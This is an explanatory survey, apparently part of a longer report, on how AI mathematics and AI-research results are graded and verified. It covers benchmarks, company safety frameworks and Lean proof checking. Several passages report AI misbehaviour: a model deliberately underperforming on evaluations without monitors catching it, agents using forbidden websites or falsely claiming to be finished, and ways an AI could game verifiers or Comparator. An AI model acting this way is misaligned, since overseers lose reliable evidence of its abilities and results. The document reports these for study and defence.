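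General AI scales are even less informative about research. "Levels of AGI", a 2023 proposal from Google DeepMind, has autonomy levels that run from tool to fully autonomous agent, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). OpenAI's five stages, which became public in 2024, are chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. Research falls under "innovators", which would have to cover problems ranging from a forgotten Erdős exercise to the Riemann hypothesis.

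### One result on three scales

One problem in Epoch's pilot shows how the grades can differ. It starts with a set of points and some groups of them, with every point in at least one group. For any selection of these groups, we count the points that are in exactly one selected group. The question is how many points there can be if this count never exceeds n. For n = 2, three points are possible with the groups {1, 2} and {1, 3}. Choosing either group gives a count of two, and so does choosing both, because point 1 is in both groups and so it isn't counted. A known formula guaranteed 43 points for n = 15, and the task was to beat the formula by a constant factor.

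The mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson conjectured in 2019 that this was possible, but could not prove it then or in several later attempts. Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* reports that Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro and that Brian confirmed it.

Brian had rated the problem "moderately interesting" on Epoch's scale of significance. He had expected a solution to suit a standard specialty journal, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. He called the actual solution exciting and planned to publish it. In July, however, Epoch removed the problem because it decided the problem had never been notable enough for the benchmark, regardless of what the solution looked like. The result is now below Epoch's lowest tier, although it is probably publication grade on the DeepMind scale.

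Under King's definitions, the result seems to be Level 1 for autonomy, because people chose a single bounded task and judged the answer. Yet Epoch marked the problem as solved by AI, a label it reserved at the time for fully autonomous results. On DeepMind's scale, the result would presumably get an A, the highest grade for autonomy.

On Cao and Yang's scale, GPT-5.4 Pro in a chat window is an L0 system. Epoch later gave the problem to other models four times each in its own test setup. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each solved it twice, and Opus 4.6 solved it once. A model that can run code to test and improve its constructions is closer to L1, so the level can differ for the same problem and solution.

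The conflict between an A and a Level 1 is only about definitions, so both grades can be right. Feng and colleagues look at who supplied the mathematics, while King also considers who chose the question. The different meanings of "Level 4" and "major advance" are also conflicts of definition.

Brian and Epoch seem to disagree about how much the problem matters, and rewording the tiers would not settle that. Definitions may also explain part of their disagreement, since Epoch's July criteria require a problem to be at least ten years old and this one is not, though Epoch doesn't give that as its reason.

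A bigger result shows the gap between importance and creativity more clearly. Experts expected OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture to reach a top journal. In July, though, Bloom wrote that AI's progress so far had used existing ideas and techniques, and gave this result as an example of a valuable connection to work in another area. In *The next Fourier transform*, Fanelli (2026) distinguishes solving a problem, which changes what people know about that problem, from a conceptual revolution, which changes which methods can move between problems. A theorem can be extremely hard and important without bringing about a conceptual revolution. A high grade for significance and a low one for creativity therefore reflect a real difference in what AI had achieved by the summer of 2026.

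Even here, some of the disagreement is about what "new" means. Liu reports that mathematicians admired the unit distance proof because its method was so new, while Bloom says its ideas already existed. The tools were well known in number theory but new to combinatorics.

When two grades seem to conflict, it helps to check first whether they rank the same thing.

| Scale | What it ranks | Levels | Who assigns the level | Result or system? |
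|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Significance and autonomy | 5 and 3 | So far, the team behind the results | Result |
| Epoch AI | Significance | 4 | Contributors and an editorial board, in advance | Result, through the problem it would solve |
| King | Autonomy | 6 | Whoever reports on the system | System |
| *AutoResearch AI* | Autonomy | 5 | Its authors | System |
| *ZGCM-1* | Autonomy, task by task | 5 | The model's developers | System |
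| Cao and Yang | Kind of creativity | 4 | Cao and Yang | System |
| Yang and colleagues | Formal theorem proving | 6 | Researchers, with benchmarks where they exist | System |
| Xie | Novelty of a proof's devices | 4, including "unclear" | An AI model | Part of a result |
| *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* | Novelty of a counterexample | 4 | A fresh copy of the model that found it | Result |

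## How is AI's ability to do AI research graded?

Machine learning has no widely used scale for grading finished results like the one mathematics now has. Instead, researchers mostly test AI systems on separate research tasks. The simplest is reproducing a published result. Harder ones are choosing experiments, solving a research problem that people have defined, judging which ideas are worth pursuing and producing a whole paper. Scores are given as percentages or ratios, and a system can do well on one test and badly on another. AI companies have levels for automated AI research, but they use them to decide how carefully to guard a model.

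### Reproducing published results

CORE-Bench, which Siegel and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether an AI agent can reproduce a paper's results when given its code. The best agent initially completed 21 percent of the hardest tasks. In December 2025 Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's creators, declared it solved after Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95 percent, including correct answers that the automatic grader had wrongly rejected.

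*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder task by withholding the code. The agent gets one of 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading conference in the field, and must write all the code from scratch. Replicating each paper would take a human expert at least several days. When the agent finishes, the testers run its code on a clean machine so they can tell real results from numbers the agent typed in.

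Each paper has a rubric, written with one of its authors, that the agent can't see. The rubric is a tree that divides the replication into smaller and smaller pieces, ending in pass-or-fail criteria. There are 8,316 of these criteria across the 20 papers. Some cover whether the code looks right, some whether it ran, and some whether the results match the paper's. Each branch is weighted by importance, and the score at every fork is the weighted average of the branches below. At a fork with two branches, an agent that satisfied everything in the branch of weight 2 and nothing in the branch of weight 1 would score 67 percent.

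An expert can take tens of hours to grade one attempt by hand, so a language model does it for about $66. Its grades matched human graders' fairly well, with an F1 score (a standard measure of accuracy) of 0.83 out of 1.

The best model in the first main test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0 percent. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2 percent, and four others scored below 10. Most of the models often stopped early, claiming either that they had finished or that they had hit a problem they couldn't solve. When Starace and colleagues removed the option to stop and told the models to work in small steps, o1 rose to 24.4 percent and Claude fell to 16.1, which reversed their ranking. o1 scored 43.4 percent when it only had to write the code and nobody ran it.

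People with doctoral training in machine learning, some of them still students, scored higher than o1 on the three papers where a full comparison was possible. The best of three human attempts at each paper averaged 41.4 percent after 48 hours of work, against 26.6 percent for o1. o1 led at first because it wrote a lot of code quickly, but it made little progress after the first hour, and people overtook it after about a day. All of these models are now obsolete, so the scores are mainly useful as a starting point.

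A high score on either benchmark would be good evidence of engineering skill. An agent that earned one would also be useful for checking published results, since many go unchecked. But a high score is weak evidence about discovery, because the agent can read in the paper which question to ask, which method works and roughly what the answer should be. The original researchers had to find all this out, probably after trying several ideas that failed and never made it into the paper. Contamination is also a problem, because the original researchers' code is online for almost all the PaperBench papers, and later models may have seen it in training even though the rules forbid looking it up. The testers caught agents using forbidden websites in 10 of 646 runs and scored those runs as zero.

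### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI models avoid wasting a fixed amount of computing power on experiments that teach them nothing. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and it tests the last two.

The test measures research taste separately from programming skill. The tested model acts as the Researcher and describes an experiment in words. A second AI, the Coder, writes the program, runs it and reports back, and the Researcher then decides what to try next. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so a Researcher can't score higher by being a better programmer. Each run has up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, and 120 hours in total. There are eight tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts.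 The details are secret to prevent contamination.

Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, did the same job with the same Coder. They had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and were paid to read up on the subject for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. They couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline.

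The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs ÷ computing time the model needs

Both times measure how long it takes to reach the same score. Two runs rarely end with equal scores, so the comparison uses the final score of the weaker one. If an expert's best result took the full 40 hours and a model matched it after 20, the multiplier is 2. The newest models differ so much from the oldest that Jaffe and Sherburn compare each model with a reference from around the same time, then convert the result into a comparison with humans.

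GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, which means it needed less than half as much computing as the best experts. Its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a person. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The 2.3 has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, mostly because a model's multiplier can vary enormously between tasks and there are only eight tasks. The speedup also applies only to efficiency. Models' performance relative to the experts, measured by the quality of the final result regardless of how long it took, has been doubling only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The experiment therefore supports both the claim that AI research taste is doubling every three months and the claim that AI research results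 are improving at the same rate as before.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether the models had come up with anything new. An AI labeled 540 of the models' chosen submissions as tuned (a known recipe with adjusted settings), composed (known parts in a new combination), modified (a known part with a changed structure) or invented (a part that doesn't exist in the literature). None was invented, and neither were any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. None of the human submissions was invented either; 72 percent were composed, 20 percent tuned and 8 percent modified. The tasks seem to reward sensible combinations of known methods, at least within 40 hours of computing, so they can't show whether AI or humans would be better at inventing something.

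The experts were still better at judging whether an improvement was real. Training the same model twice can give slightly different scores by chance. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest humans measured this variation at the start and later ignored any smaller gains. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

Real research also tends to lack the clear score these tasks provide. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and told the models only that a score existed. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, because the human experts could see their scores. Still, models plausibly lose much of their efficiency when they have to work out for themselves what counts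 as progress.

### Solving a defined research problem

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues tested AI agents at Anthropic on problems from alignment research, which tries to make AI behave as people intend. The agents reduced ten kinds of failure in small models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

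This is closer to real research than a replication is, because no paper contained the answer. But as "well-characterized" in the title indicates, people had already identified each failure and found a way to measure it, so an agent could try a method, check the measurement and try another. Many worries about AI, such as what a much more capable model might do, have no such measurement.

AI's progress on a problem also depends on how much work people have already done on it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI, gave six models up to $10,000 of computing each for an optimization task on which people had spent an estimated $250,000 worth of effort. According to the newsletter *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made improvements of 1 to 1.5 percent. The study left out newer models, and it tested AI working alone, whereas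 most researchers who use AI work alongside it. The same models might have quickly found large improvements on a problem nobody had worked on, so a claim that AI improved on the human result is hard to interpret without knowing how hard people had tried.

### Judging which ideas are worth pursuing

In all of these tests, someone else chose the problem. *rTaste* (2026) comes closer to testing that choice by giving agents a published paper and letting them decide what to test next. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests judgment without any experiments. A model reads two proposals for AI safety research and predicts which one an experienced researcher preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right on 60 percent of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for human researchers.

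The human figure of 77 percent is for relatively clear cases, and people probably do much worse on typical proposals. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the pairs of proposals on which one researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion and gave scores at least two points apart. Before the discussion and this filtering, researchers agreed with colleagues from the other discussion group only 53 percent of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin.

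The models judged the same clear cases, but without anyone to discuss them with. Only Fable 5 did better than chance, and only narrowly, since random guessing on 92 pairs will often score anywhere from 40 to 60 percent. It dropped to 48 percent when told to think less. Swapping the order of the two proposals could shift a model's estimate by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that answered the prompt neatly, although they had been told not to focus on this.

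In November, Sarah Wang reran the test on three newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, and two of them scored close to chance. The results show no sign of the rapid improvement that TasteVal found. One explanation is that it's hard to train models on a skill with so few reliable answers. Another is that the test's answers aren't very reliable. They are researchers' opinions about research that nobody has carried out, so a model with better judgment than the researchers would lose marks for disagreeing with them.

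*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) judged AI research proposals against what researchers went on to publish, rather than by asking for opinions. It gave six models the literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals and compared them with papers published in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions but were much worse at predicting the concrete approaches. Published papers are a reasonable guide to what the field valued, but this method would count a brilliant proposal as a miss if no human thought of the idea in 2026.

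### Producing a whole paper

The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI released in 2024, was an early attempt to automate the whole research process. As King describes it, the system generated ideas, ran code, analyzed the results, wrote a manuscript and put it through simulated peer review. King points out that a language model that writes a research paper "is not necessarily an AI Scientist". It would also have to revise its hypotheses in response to what it found, and a finished manuscript doesn't prove that it did.

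Real reviewers are a better test than simulated ones. In *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada and colleagues (2025) submitted three papers generated by an improved version of the AI Scientist to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations, with the organizers' permission. One scored high enough to be accepted, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed in advance.

This was a real achievement for 2025, since the reviewers weren't told which papers came from an AI and found one of them good enough. But workshops are partly for preliminary work, and they accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conference. Sakana itself judged that none of the three papers met the main conference's standard. Reviewers also rarely rerun the experiments, so acceptance means the paper looked sound to a few knowledgeable readers, not that its results were correct. And one in three is not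 the system's success rate, because people had picked those three papers from a larger number it produced.

### When a level triggers safeguards

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, a policy on which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what precautions those capabilities require. All three cover automated AI research, because AI that speeds up its own development could advance faster than people can make it safe.

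OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, has two levels for "AI self-improvement". A model is High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. Evidence of that would be an AI research scientist that outperforms humans, or a pace of progress, sustained for several months, at which each new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. A High model requires strong security. If a model reached Critical, OpenAI would halt development until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

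Anthropic's policy of May 2025 sets two levels for AI's ability to do AI research. The first is fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely for the company, and the second is dramatically accelerating AI progress. The first requires stronger protection against theft of the model and a written case that Anthropic has dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. The second requires even tighter security. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 also has two levels. One applies when AI has already made the field's progress substantially faster, and the other when AI can replace any team at Google that works on improving AI algorithms, at a similar cost. These levels call for greater security and a safety review, including before large-scale use inside the company.

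The first level means something different on each of the three scales. A superb assistant could reach OpenAI's High level even if it couldn't do a junior researcher's job unsupervised, and a model could automate that job without noticeably speeding up the field. Saying that a model "reached the first threshold" is therefore as ambiguous as saying that it reached "Level 4" on a scale of autonomy.

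None of the definitions specifies a test score, so the companies must decide what evidence is enough. Starace and colleagues suggested PaperBench as a measure for all three frameworks, but a replication test covers only part of what each framework describes. OpenAI's safety report on its November models, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), separates the evaluations used to assess the High level from those that are only informational.

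In that report, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High for self-improvement, making it the company's first publicly released model at that level. GPT-6.2 Sol, released at the same time, had not reached it. OpenAI wrote that it had applied its strongest safeguards yet to both models and tightened internal security. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), a review of the report, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for admitting that Astra had reached High, but doubted that the safeguards would be enough when they were needed most.

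The same Astra scored below chance on TASTE. The two findings are compatible, because an excellent engineering assistant may still be unable to tell which proposals deserve funding.

A company that announces a mathematical breakthrough benefits from a high grade, and is usually just embarrassed if the grade is wrong. Under a safety framework, however, a high grade brings expense and delay, and a grade that is too low leaves a dangerous model without the protection it needs. It therefore makes sense to require strong evidence both before awarding a high level for an achievement and before ruling one out for safety. OpenAI applied this safety standard in 2026 to a different risk, cyberattacks. It announced that it could not "rule out" the Critical level for a coming model, without waiting for proof that the model had reached it.

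Tests can easily underestimate what a model can do. Jaffe and Sherburn suspect that their results are too low in some respects, since they made little effort to get the best performance from each model and spent about a thirtieth as much on the strongest one as on a human expert. Two models also refused to do one of the eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn treated these refusals as missing data, but counting them as failures would have made the models look less capable.

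A model may also perform below its ability on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught. These tests were artificial and don't show that Astra does this uninstructed, but they make a low score less reassuring because the monitors meant to detect such behavior can miss it.

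If the efficiency of the best models really doubles every three months, even an accurate level assigned in the spring could be badly out of date by the autumn. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, the median date for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that eight small tasks on one chip are a good guide to research that uses many thousands of chips. The trend still suggests that companies should repeat these assessments often, including on unreleased models.

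## How is an AI result shown to be correct?

Mathematicians have three main ways to check an AI's answer. Experts can read the proof. If the answer is a concrete object, such as a number or a network, a program can test whether it has the required properties. If the proof is written in a language such as Lean, a computer can check every step. This formal checking is the best of the three at catching mistakes in an argument, but people still have to confirm that the statement the computer checked is the one they meant to prove.

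### Expert reading

First Proof is the most informative public test of expert reading, partly because its organizers kept changing their method. The first round, in February 2026, was very informal. According to *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the organizers let anyone attempt the ten questions in any way, did not verify how much humans had helped the AI, and left correctness to an online discussion.

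Google DeepMind's Aletheia offered answers to six of the ten questions, and the experts who read one of these answers split five to two over whether it was correct. Experts can split like this even when nobody has misread the proof, because they can differ over how much detail a proof may leave out.

Unstated conventions can also mislead an AI checker. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) uses an AI agent to examine Aletheia's two proofs for the seventh question, one valid and one with a well-hidden fatal error. Specialists answering this question take it for granted that the symmetry groups involved can be written as matrices, which isn't true of all such groups. An AI that doesn't know this convention is liable to report the assumption as a flaw and overlook the real error, so the researchers spelled out the convention before testing the agent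 on the faulty proof.

OpenAI tried all ten questions with an internal model and at first thought its answer to the second was probably right. Six days after OpenAI released its answers, its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reported that the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis had led the company to believe this one was wrong. That left "at least five" answers it thought had a high chance of being correct. OpenAI's staff had also suggested strategies for the model to retry, asked it to clarify some proofs after experts commented, and sometimes picked the best of several attempts. The first round therefore produced neither a firm count of correct answers nor a good measure of what AI could do alone.

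For the second round, in May and June, the organizers ran the AI systems themselves. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organizers considered human referees essential because AI can take unconventional routes to a solution and can also make things up. They collected ten new questions that mathematicians had already answered in unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. The mathematicians first tried their candidate questions on several AI models, and the organizers dropped two that followed quickly from published work.

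The four systems tested were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses (programs that call publicly available models and organize their work) from academic teams. Each system had 24 hours and one attempt, with no human input after the start. A technical problem prevented one system from answering one question, so there were 39 solutions to grade.

Thirty referees graded the solutions double-blind, two or three to each. The organizers hid the systems' identities behind animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. The four grades were essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and rejection, and the first two counted as passes. To separate minor from major errors, referees asked whether they would trust a specialist to fix the problem without anyone reviewing the correction. A passing solution could therefore contain a real mistake, as long as it was easy to repair.

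Seven of the ten questions received at least one passing grade. Two others had solutions that needed major revisions. No system made substantial progress on the remaining question, in metric geometry, although its author, Larry Guth, had answered it as a postdoc in about two weeks, spending a third of his working time on it. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, put the best system's score at "six or seven", and the organizers' later figures imply seven.

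The referees noticed that AI solutions tended to cover routine steps in detail and rush through the hardest ones. Some asserted that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", and others cited papers that didn't contain the result. This could mislead a busy reader, who might take the detail as a sign of care.

A third round, in October, introduced negative marks so that a wrong answer would score lower than no answer. First Proof (2026) reported that the best harness answered nine of ten new questions correctly, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered seven by itself. A system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, answered none.

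This round also needed about thirty referees. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that experts have to repeat this work for every new system, and that the experts' judgments are subjective. Thirty people can check a few dozen short proofs, but not the hundreds of manuscripts that OpenAI released in October. OpenAI has already retracted three of those manuscripts because of a sign error.

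AI may make expert reading faster. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of a generalized version of the hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

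### Programs that test an answer

A whole-number solution to an equation may be hard to find, but a computer can confirm one by substituting it into the equation. The verifiers in FrontierMath: Open Problems work this way, though some are much more complicated. Epoch AI tests the verifiers on problem variants that have known solutions, and counts a problem as solved only after a mathematician confirms the answer.

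Some of these verifiers accept strong numerical evidence instead of proof. If an AI writes a program that factors several enormous numbers faster than experts believe is possible with known methods, the AI has almost certainly found something interesting. But the tests don't prove that the program works on every number.

HorizonMath, another benchmark of unsolved problems, has a similar difficulty. Some of its 101 problems ask for an exact formula for a quantity that mathematicians can calculate only approximately. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the verifier compares the formula's value with a very precise reference value. An AI could cheat by writing the known digits into its formula, so a language model screens the answers for tricks like this.

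A formula found without cheating can still match the target number by coincidence. The number e^(π√163) is within a trillionth of a whole number, but it isn't one. HorizonMath therefore recommends treating the formulas it accepts as conjectures until somebody proves them.

Verifiers can also reject correct answers. Epoch withdrew two problems in July 2026 because of this risk, including the one about untying knots. This kind of error is probably harder to notice than a wrong acceptance, because a mathematician looks at the answers a verifier accepts, but no one has much reason to look at the ones it rejects.

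A verifier also can't confirm that no solution exists. If a problem requires finding a network with certain properties and no such network exists, an AI that proves this gets no credit from the verifier. Epoch estimates that between 10 and 40 percent of its problems are unsolvable in the form it requires.

### What Comparator guarantees

Most open problems require a proof of a general statement. Such a proof can be written formally in Lean, where a relatively small program called the kernel checks it.

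Lean's ordinary success message is good enough for people who trust the author of the code. Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends more caution with AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed, which it puts in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead. For these cases, the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, provides a program called Comparator. It works as follows:

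1. A trusted person writes a "challenge" file containing the statement of the theorem, with a placeholder called "sorry" instead of a proof. The AI's "solution" file contains the same statement and a proof.
2. Comparator builds both files in a sandbox, which stops code hidden in the solution from tampering with the rest of the computer. It then exports the results in a format that can't run any code.
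3. It checks that the two statements are identical, along with every definition they depend on. Otherwise an AI could redefine "prime number" and make a hard theorem trivial.
4. It checks which axioms the proof uses. The usual setting permits only Lean's three standard ones, which include a form of the axiom of choice. A proof that simply assumes its conclusion fails this check, and so does one with a gap, because Lean treats "sorry" as an extra axiom.
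5. It runs the whole exported proof through the kernel from the beginning, without relying on anything that happened when the AI compiled it.

If the solution passes, it proves the statement in the challenge file without unauthorized assumptions, and the kernel accepts every step. This is a much stronger guarantee than a referee can give.

The guarantee is also narrow, and the program's documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, shows how an AI could exploit it. Suppose a challenge asks an AI to fill in a blank with "true" or "false" and prove that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to its answer. The AI could instead write "the Riemann hypothesis" and easily prove that the statement is equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this useless answer. The documentation therefore requires another check, possibly by a person, whenever the AI fills in part of the statement.

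### Bugs in the checker

The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Lean's kernel and nanoda, a separately written checker, both accepted the disproof, but it was invalid.

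*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Kumar's proof relied on two unrelated bugs, one in Lean and one in nanoda. The nanoda bug had already been fixed, but the proof had passed a week-old version. Lean's developers issued a fix for the other bug an hour after it was reported.

An OpenAI researcher used AI to search the Lean kernel for more bugs and found several, all of which nanoda, a second checker, caught. Days earlier, Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, had questioned the value of second checkers. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed, which was a fair criticism at the time.

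Lean now also comes with a checker called con-leche, which has a mathematical proof that it is reliable. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura explains that Claude wrote the checker and the proof under close human supervision. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, which assumes that standard set theory is consistent. A bug in the software that turns con-leche into a working program could still cause errors, so a second version, con-ron, is written in another programming language.

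Breitner, who supervised this work, had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). A false proof would now have to get past several quite different programs at once. For an important result that has passed all of them, a mistake in the statement is a more realistic worry than a bug.

### A perfect proof of the wrong statement

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, shows how easily a formal statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

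Sometimes the difficulty lies in the original question. The first part of Erdős problem 741 concerns a set of whole numbers whose pairwise sums have positive density. Can the set always be split in two so that the pairwise sums within each part also have positive density?

The density of a set is roughly the fraction of all whole numbers that belong to it. To calculate it, we count the members up to N, divide by N and see what happens as N grows. For example, numbers that begin with the digit 1 make up 11 percent of the numbers up to 99, 56 percent of those up to 199 and 11 percent again of those up to 999. The fraction never settles on one value, so this set has no exact density. Its upper density, the highest level that the fraction keeps returning to, is 5/9, and its lower density, the lowest such level, is 1/9.

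The answer to Erdős Problem 741 depends on the kind of density. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI agent disproved the version with exact density and proved the version with upper density. The version with lower density is still open. Lean can confirm that both of the agent's proofs are valid, but not which version Erdős had in mind. The Erdős problems website now marks the problem as solved, which is a human judgment.

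A specialist can usually spot a mistake in a short statement, but stating some theorems takes thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. According to Buzzard, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He says that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

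The code may also prove less than the paper does. Buzzard found that for around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which dates from 1960, but the code's main result is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that a computer had checked the main theorem.

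A Lean proof may use a different argument from the written proof even when both prove the same theorem. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written one. An AI can change the argument while writing code that Lean will accept, so a successful check doesn't show that the written proof is sound.

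Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program can faithfully translate every possible mathematical text. A specialist can still check one theorem. If the formal statement is right and the Lean proof is valid, the theorem is true, even if the accompanying paper is wrong.

### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis was unusually well suited to formal checking because its statement is short and was already in Mathlib when the proof appeared. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described the statement more than a year before the proof. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no ordinary value there, but Lean requires a value everywhere.

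The size of the Riemann proof, 17 million lines in 175,187 files, was a practical difficulty. Anthropic's earlier formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was smaller, at 13 million lines, but Buzzard's computer still ran out of memory when he tried to compile it. Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) recorded the checks he ran at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on the day of the release. By late afternoon, Greenwich time, every file had compiled without errors. Over the next few hours, the proof passed the axiom check and a replay of every file through Lean's kernel, and the checkers nanoda, con-leche and lean4lean accepted it. Con-leche took only about three minutes. The older versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean neither accepted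 nor rejected the proof, because they didn't support one of its definitions.

Comparator was still running that evening but had finished by the next day, when the Lean and Mathlib communities announced that the proof met all four criteria Buzzard had published nine days earlier. Experts had vetted the statement, the code compiled, it proved that exact statement, and the proof was valid according to several independent checkers. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.

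On November 21, Rubinstein (2026) of the University of Waterloo also reported, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, that his checks had found no errors. Both he and Sutherland ran their checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic product. Claude had also helped to find the proof, but the verdicts came from the checking programs, and anyone can download the files and run the same programs without Claude.

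On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines that they had rewritten with Claude. It proves the same five theorems, including the generalized hypothesis for a family of related functions. The next day Rubinstein confirmed that all six kernels he ran had accepted it, after five hours. His computers didn't allow Comparator's sandbox, but Sutherland ran the check with it and got the same result.

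Mathematicians could therefore be sure that the hypothesis was true before they could explain why. On November 22, Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft guide to the argument, written with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other statements but doesn't fully prove any of them. The Lean code does, but few people would want to read it.

### Correct answers that aren't new or important

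One question in First Proof's second round was about Möbius bands, the loops made by giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining the ends. Richard Schwartz of Brown University had proved that the strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide, which settled a conjecture open for almost 50 years. For First Proof he set a variant that his theorem didn't directly cover. He wrote beforehand that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that didn't resemble his own.

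Three AI systems solved it, all by adapting his published proof. Several solutions borrowed his phrasing and even his labels without citing him, which Abouzaid and colleagues say would have counted as plagiarism if a human had done it. The organizers had told referees not to fail a correct and comprehensible solution for poor citations, so these could still pass. On a question about random processes, one system passed with a new approach that impressed the referees. Lean would accept a formal version of either kind of proof, because it doesn't check where an idea came from.

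In First Proof's third round, referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately (*Third Batch Benchmark*, 2026). They judged seven of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions correct, but only four of the ten had adequate citations.

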